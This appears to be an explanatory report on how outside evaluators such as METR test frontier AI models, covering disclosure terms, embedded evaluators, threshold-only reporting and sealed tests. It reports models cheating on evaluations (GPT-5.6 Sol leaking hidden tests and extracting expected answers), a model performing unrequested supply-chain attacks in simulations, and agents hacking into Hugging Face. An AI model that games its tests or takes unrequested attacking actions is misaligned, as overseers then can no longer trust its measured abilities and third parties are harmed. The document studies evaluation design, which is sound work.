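METR is a nonprofit that measures what AI models can do with little human help. Its *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control* lists 15 reports on particular models since 2023. METR wrote 12 of them in partnership with a developer. It wrote the other three, on the Chinese DeepSeek and Qwen models, without any company's involvement. METR takes no payment for this work, though some developers give it free access to their models.

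For its June 2026 report on OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, METR (2026) signed a non-disclosure agreement, and OpenAI's communications and legal teams had to approve the text. METR says in a footnote that both sides understood this review as a check for confidential material, and that METR changed none of its conclusions because of it. But OpenAI would have had the legal right to block any conclusion about risk that depended on non-public information. METR therefore asks readers not to treat the evaluation as robust formal oversight.

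An earlier METR report, on GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, was published under the same kind of agreement. It used METR's main measure, the 50% time horizon, which is the length of task (measured by how long it takes a skilled human) that a model completes half the time. METR gave both OpenAI and the public an estimate of 162 minutes, a range of 75 to 350 minutes, and its judgment that the model was a low-risk improvement.

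Evaluators sometimes give the developer a separate report. For its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, METR tested internal models at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, then wrote a private report for each company, followed by a public one. The companies could decide which non-public evidence was published, but they had no editorial control. METR also stated that none of the redacted information was important to its conclusions, except where the report said otherwise. Readers can't check this statement, but it makes METR accountable for what was left out.

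METR also reviews developers' own risk reports. METR (2026) read an unredacted version of Anthropic's report on the risk of sabotage by Claude Opus 4.6, and its review covered the redactions in the public version. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* notes that Anthropic relied substantially on non-public evidence, including internal test suites and a survey of how staff used its models. METR didn't assess whether Anthropic was right to leave that evidence out.

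Most of these arrangements are based on the idea that evaluators should tell developers what they find. OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) describes outside assessments as a way to validate safety claims and protect against blind spots, which the company can't do without learning the results. In NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026), Patricia Paskov of AVERI, whose staff read the model's answers in the Gemini enclave test, describes a cycle of testing, fixing and testing again before release. That cycle is useful for repairing a safeguard, but when the test measures a dangerous ability, the cycle can supply the optimisation signal that threshold-only reporting is meant to remove.

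### Embedded evaluators

In September 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI promised to let outside evaluators work inside their companies with access similar to an employee's. This came after OpenAI's agents had hacked into Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. The evaluators examine safety practices and how models behave in training, as well as test scores.

Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) says that the company can't publish everything relevant to safety because some of it could help malicious actors and some is commercially sensitive. Instead, evaluators see the information and publish evidence and reasoned conclusions. According to Reuters' *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push*, six METR employees have company hardware, office space and roughly the same access as Anthropic's risk-assessment teams. They can't access customer data,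 legally privileged information or the model's architecture.

Anthropic is developing three tiers of access for evaluators. Evaluators in the first tier, such as the biosecurity nonprofit SecureBio, carry out narrow investigations and need approval to publish. Those in the second tier have more access and can publish without approval, subject to redactions that they can challenge in public. METR is in the third tier, which combines employee-like access with similar publication rights.

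OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* followed in November and described pilots by four organisations, including METR, Apollo Research and Transluce, which study how models behave. The table compares some of both companies' terms with those of METR's June report.

| Arrangement | What the evaluator sees | What it can publish |
|---|---|---|
| METR on GPT-5.6 Sol, June 2026 | The model, its raw reasoning and answers to a questionnaire | A report that OpenAI had to approve |
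| SecureBio at Anthropic | The chemical and biological chapter of a risk report | Findings that Anthropic approves |
| METR at Anthropic | Roughly what Anthropic's risk-assessment teams see | Its findings, with narrow redactions that it can dispute in public |
| Apollo Research at OpenAI, four months | Selected models, training data and flagged behaviour | Two reports, with redactions of confidential information |
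| Transluce at OpenAI, six weeks | Internal alignment tests and their results | Findings, except results on internal-only models |

*OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, by thezvi, quotes an unusual rule in Apollo's terms. Apollo can publish what it learns in conversations with OpenAI staff only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo can say so and explain how the refusal limits its conclusions. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) calls the right to explain such limits "meta-transparency". A threshold-only report would need something similar, such as a public statement of who set the threshold, how many runs the evaluator made and who else saw the score.

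Critics say that OpenAI's pilots fall short of its promise. In Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, points out that none of the assessors can read the company's internal messages and that only two seem able to talk to employees. OpenAI replied that there are no established standards yet for embedded evaluations and that it expects to deepen the relationships. Anthropic has drawn criticism over its financial ties to an evaluator. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* reports that Anthropic will pay the consulting firm Accenture, an existing business partner, to act as an embedded evaluator. A group of evaluators has argued in an open letter that embedded evaluators should not have other significant business with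 the company under review.

These disputes matter more for a threshold-only report than for a long one, because a reader who receives only a pass or fail can't look for gaps in the reasoning and has to rely almost entirely on the evaluator's independence.

### When a developer announces that a model has crossed a threshold

Developers also announce when their own models reach a threshold. On 1 September 2026 OpenAI named GPT-6 Astra its first model at the Critical level for cybersecurity, the highest level in its safety framework. Taken alone, the announcement is a pass in the sense used here. But OpenAI had already said in August that it couldn't rule out this level, so outsiders knew the model was close. Later that month the UK AI Security Institute reported a graded result for a pre-release version of Astra with OpenAI's cyber safeguards switched off. In 29.2% of simulated runs, the model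 carried out a supply-chain attack that nobody had asked for, compared with 6.3% for GPT-5.6 Sol.

Anthropic uses a threshold called CB-2 for help with novel chemical or biological weapons. In June 2026 it judged that Claude Mythos 5 had not crossed CB-2, but it also said that without safeguards the model could significantly help well-resourced attackers. A threshold-only report would have left out the second statement, which is the one a regulator might act on.

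Anthropic's system card for an older model, Claude Opus 4.5, contains the same mixture. It includes a long series of test results alongside Anthropic's decision to release the model under AI Safety Level 3, one of the company's standard sets of safeguards. In all these cases, the declaration summarises a judgement that people made from several kinds of evidence, rather than the output of a fixed program that compared one score with one threshold.

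### The case for publishing more

*STREAM (ChemBio)*, the reporting standard for chemical and biological tests, calls on developers to publish far more than a pass-or-fail result. It argues that governments need detailed evidence to avoid both too much caution and too little, and that researchers can't correct a young science if they can't see its methods. It also cites Volkswagen, whose diesel cars passed emissions tests for years while the company manipulated the testing. An emissions test compares a measurement with a legal limit, much as a threshold-only report compares a result with a threshold.

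*What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (Reed, McCaslin and Righetti, 2025) used the standard to assess the company reports on OpenAI's o3, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 and Google DeepMind's Gemini 2.5 Pro, which were among the most detailed of their time. At least one company had fully or partly met 16 of the 23 criteria, but individual tests met fewer. The best-documented test in the Gemini report met five of its 19 applicable criteria, at least in part, and the best in the Claude report met 11 of 23.

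None of the three companies gave an example question, a full account of how testers had prompted the model, or concrete conditions that would prove its conclusion wrong. The last omission is the most serious for thresholds, because readers can't tell whether the results support a claim that a model is below a danger line unless the company says what score would put it above the line. For example, o3 matched or beat human experts on most of the biology tests OpenAI reported, yet OpenAI concluded that the model was still short of the danger level and didn't explain what result would have changed that conclusion.

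Reed and colleagues also show how a test's format can hide progress. OpenAI gave o3 a set of virology problems as multiple-choice questions with one correct option, and both o3 and its predecessor o1 scored 59%. When SecureBio, which had created the test, later required models to pick every correct option, o1 scored 35% and o3 scored 44%. With a threshold of 40%, o1 would have failed this harder version and o3 would have passed, but no threshold could have separated them in the easier format.

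One of their examples, though, supports the use of thresholds. Google published six percentages for Gemini 2.5 Pro without saying how people scored on the same tests. When Reed and colleagues added scores for human experts, the model came out ahead on three tests and plausibly level on the other three. Most readers would learn more from "scored above the experts" than from the percentage alone. But the comparison was flawed because the experts had taken the virology test in a harder format than the model had, and a reader who saw only "above the experts" couldn't have known that.

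### Reasons for withholding detail

Companies have both safety and commercial reasons to withhold information. A published question from a weapons test might teach someone something dangerous or end up in training data, and details about training could help a competitor. One person told Reuters that information companies regard as valuable intellectual property is often relevant to judging a model's risks. Evaluators and companies therefore have to argue over each item. *Total research transparency would be nice*, a forum post by someone who had just run a long assessment of several AI companies, complains that evaluators have to justify in advance each piece of information they want to share.

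Under *STREAM (ChemBio)*, a developer can leave sensitive details out of its public report if it shows them to an independent third party, such as a government institute, and includes a statement from that party. Reed and colleagues counted a missing detail as reported when such a statement covered it.

All these reasons concern outsiders. None of the evaluators' published terms include a provision for withholding results to deny the developer an optimisation signal, so an evaluator who wanted to do that would have to negotiate new terms.

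### What a single bit leaves out

In the 400-task example, a model with a true ability of 48% solves 192 tasks on average, but it reaches the passing score of 200 by chance more than one time in five. The table shows the chance of a pass for different abilities. The last column gives that chance when the evaluator runs the whole test five times and compares the average score with the threshold.

| True ability | Chance of a pass, one run | Chance of a pass, average of five runs |
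|---|---|---|
| 45% | 2.5% | Under 0.1% |
| 48% | 23% | 4% |
| 50% | 52% | 51% |
| 52% | 80% | 97% |
| 55% | 98% | Over 99.9% |

The five runs take more computing time, but the report still gives at most one bit of information. Repeating the test reduces only the effect of random variation between runs. If the hidden tasks happen to suit the model, it will do well every time, and the evaluator needs more tasks to reduce that error.

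A regulator who saw a score of 192 could ask for another test, but one who saw only a fail would have no particular reason to.

The loss is greater when a regulator follows several models over time. Suppose a developer's successive versions have true abilities of 25%, 35% and 45%. All three will almost certainly fail, and the fourth, at 55%, will almost certainly pass. Anyone who had seen the scores would have expected that pass and could have used the time between the third and fourth versions to prepare. With only pass-or-fail reports, the regulator gets no warning until a model already has the ability. An evaluator can compensate by setting the threshold well below the level at which the ability becomes dangerous, but must then guess how much time that will leave to prepare.

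### When the scoring rule decides the result

METR's June 2026 test of GPT-5.6 Sol shows a problem that more tasks wouldn't solve. Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it* reports that METR gave the model more than 100 coding tasks, which take people from a few minutes to a full day. The model cheated more often than any other public model METR had tested in the same way. In one task, it hid code in its draft submissions that revealed information about the hidden tests, and in another it extracted source code containing the expected answer.

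METR usually counts cheating as failure. It also calculated what would happen if it discarded those attempts or counted them as successes.

| Treatment of cheating | Estimated 50% time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Counts as failure (METR's standard rule) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discarded | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Counts as success | Over 270 hours | Not given |

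If a regulator had set a threshold of 40 hours, about a week of human work, the model would have failed under METR's standard rule and passed under the other two. At a threshold of 100 hours, it would have passed only if cheating counted as success. The choice of rule can change whether the model passes at any threshold between 11.3 and 270 hours.

METR's standard rule is sensible for measuring software skill, because a model that steals the answer hasn't shown that it can do the task. But a model that finds and exploits a flaw in its test environment has shown some hacking ability, and a regulator worried about cyberattacks might want to count that. Discarding the attempts avoids choosing between these rules but removes several of the longest and most informative tasks, which explains the very wide interval.

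METR concluded that none of the three numbers was a robust measurement. It still judged that GPT-5.6 Sol did not reach OpenAI's Critical threshold for AI self-improvement, based on other scores that OpenAI had shared and on the long-term trend in AI capabilities. That judgment may well be right, but if METR had published only "not Critical", readers wouldn't have known that its own main test was inconclusive.

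The cheating would also be a problem for a sealed test. METR found it by examining what the model had done, but a program inside an enclave would have to detect cheating by itself or count stolen answers as solved tasks, and any mistakes it made would affect the hidden score.

Smaller choices have similar effects. Google DeepMind first reported a score of about 0.15 on its test of AI research skill, which gave the model one attempt at each task. When it recalculated the score to allow several attempts, it got about 0.72. An evaluator with a threshold of 0.5 would have reported a fail and then a pass, as in the earlier case of GPT-4 Turbo and the buffer overflows. Evaluators therefore need to publish their rules for attempts, cheating and unreadable answers along with the threshold, before they see any results.

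### More thresholds or a few cleared readers

An evaluator could restore some of the lost warning by adding thresholds. With thresholds at 20%, 30%, 40% and 50%, the versions at 25%, 35% and 45% in the earlier example would probably each cross a new one, and the regulator would see the model approaching the danger level. Four thresholds give five possible outcomes, so each report carries at most 2.3 bits of information.

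The developer would see the same progress if it received these reports. Even if it were told only when a version crossed a new threshold, 100 reports could produce about 4.6 million different transcripts, or 22 bits, compared with 6.7 bits for a single threshold. It could also use the one-bit gradient method near any of the four thresholds, long before its model was dangerous. The lower thresholds are therefore safer if only the regulator sees the results and one query budget covers all four.

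The "unclear" result suggested earlier would also help with borderline scores. If the evaluator reports a fail for scores below 180 tasks, a pass for 220 or more, and "unclear" in between, the model with a true ability of 48% gets "unclear" about 89% of the time and a false pass about 0.3% of the time. "Unclear" would also have suited METR's result for GPT-5.6 Sol, if it could mean that the test itself had gone wrong.

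Some procedures already exist for the other compromise, in which only a few cleared people see the full score. METR's *How we protect confidential information* (2026) describes six levels of confidentiality, from public to internally siloed, and Anthropic's tiers likewise match what evaluators see to what they may publish. But these systems protect the developer's secrets from outsiders. Hiding a score from the developer requires different safeguards, which are hard to maintain for an evaluator who works in the developer's offices on its hardware. The people who hold the hidden scores should therefore work elsewhere, on equipment the developer doesn't control.

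The cleared readers' reactions could also give the score away, just as an order to halt deployment can reveal a pass.

### The nuclear precedent

The nuclear inspection devices described earlier, which show only a green or red light, must satisfy two parties who distrust each other. The host, the country that owns the object, must be sure the device can't store or transmit the measurement. The inspector must be sure the light depends on a real measurement and that no hidden switch turns it green.

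If the host builds the device, the inspector suspects a switch, and if the inspector builds it, the host suspects a hidden memory. An inspector who takes the device apart after using it might recover the secret, so the host will want to forbid this. One solution is to build several identical devices and let the inspector randomly choose which to use and which to dismantle. The two sides can also test the device on unclassified objects whose properties they both know.

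An evaluator could check a sealed AI test by first running it on two public models, one known to be far below the threshold and the other far above it. If the first failed and the second passed, both sides would see that the result depends on ability. They wouldn't learn how the test handles a model near the threshold or one that cheats.
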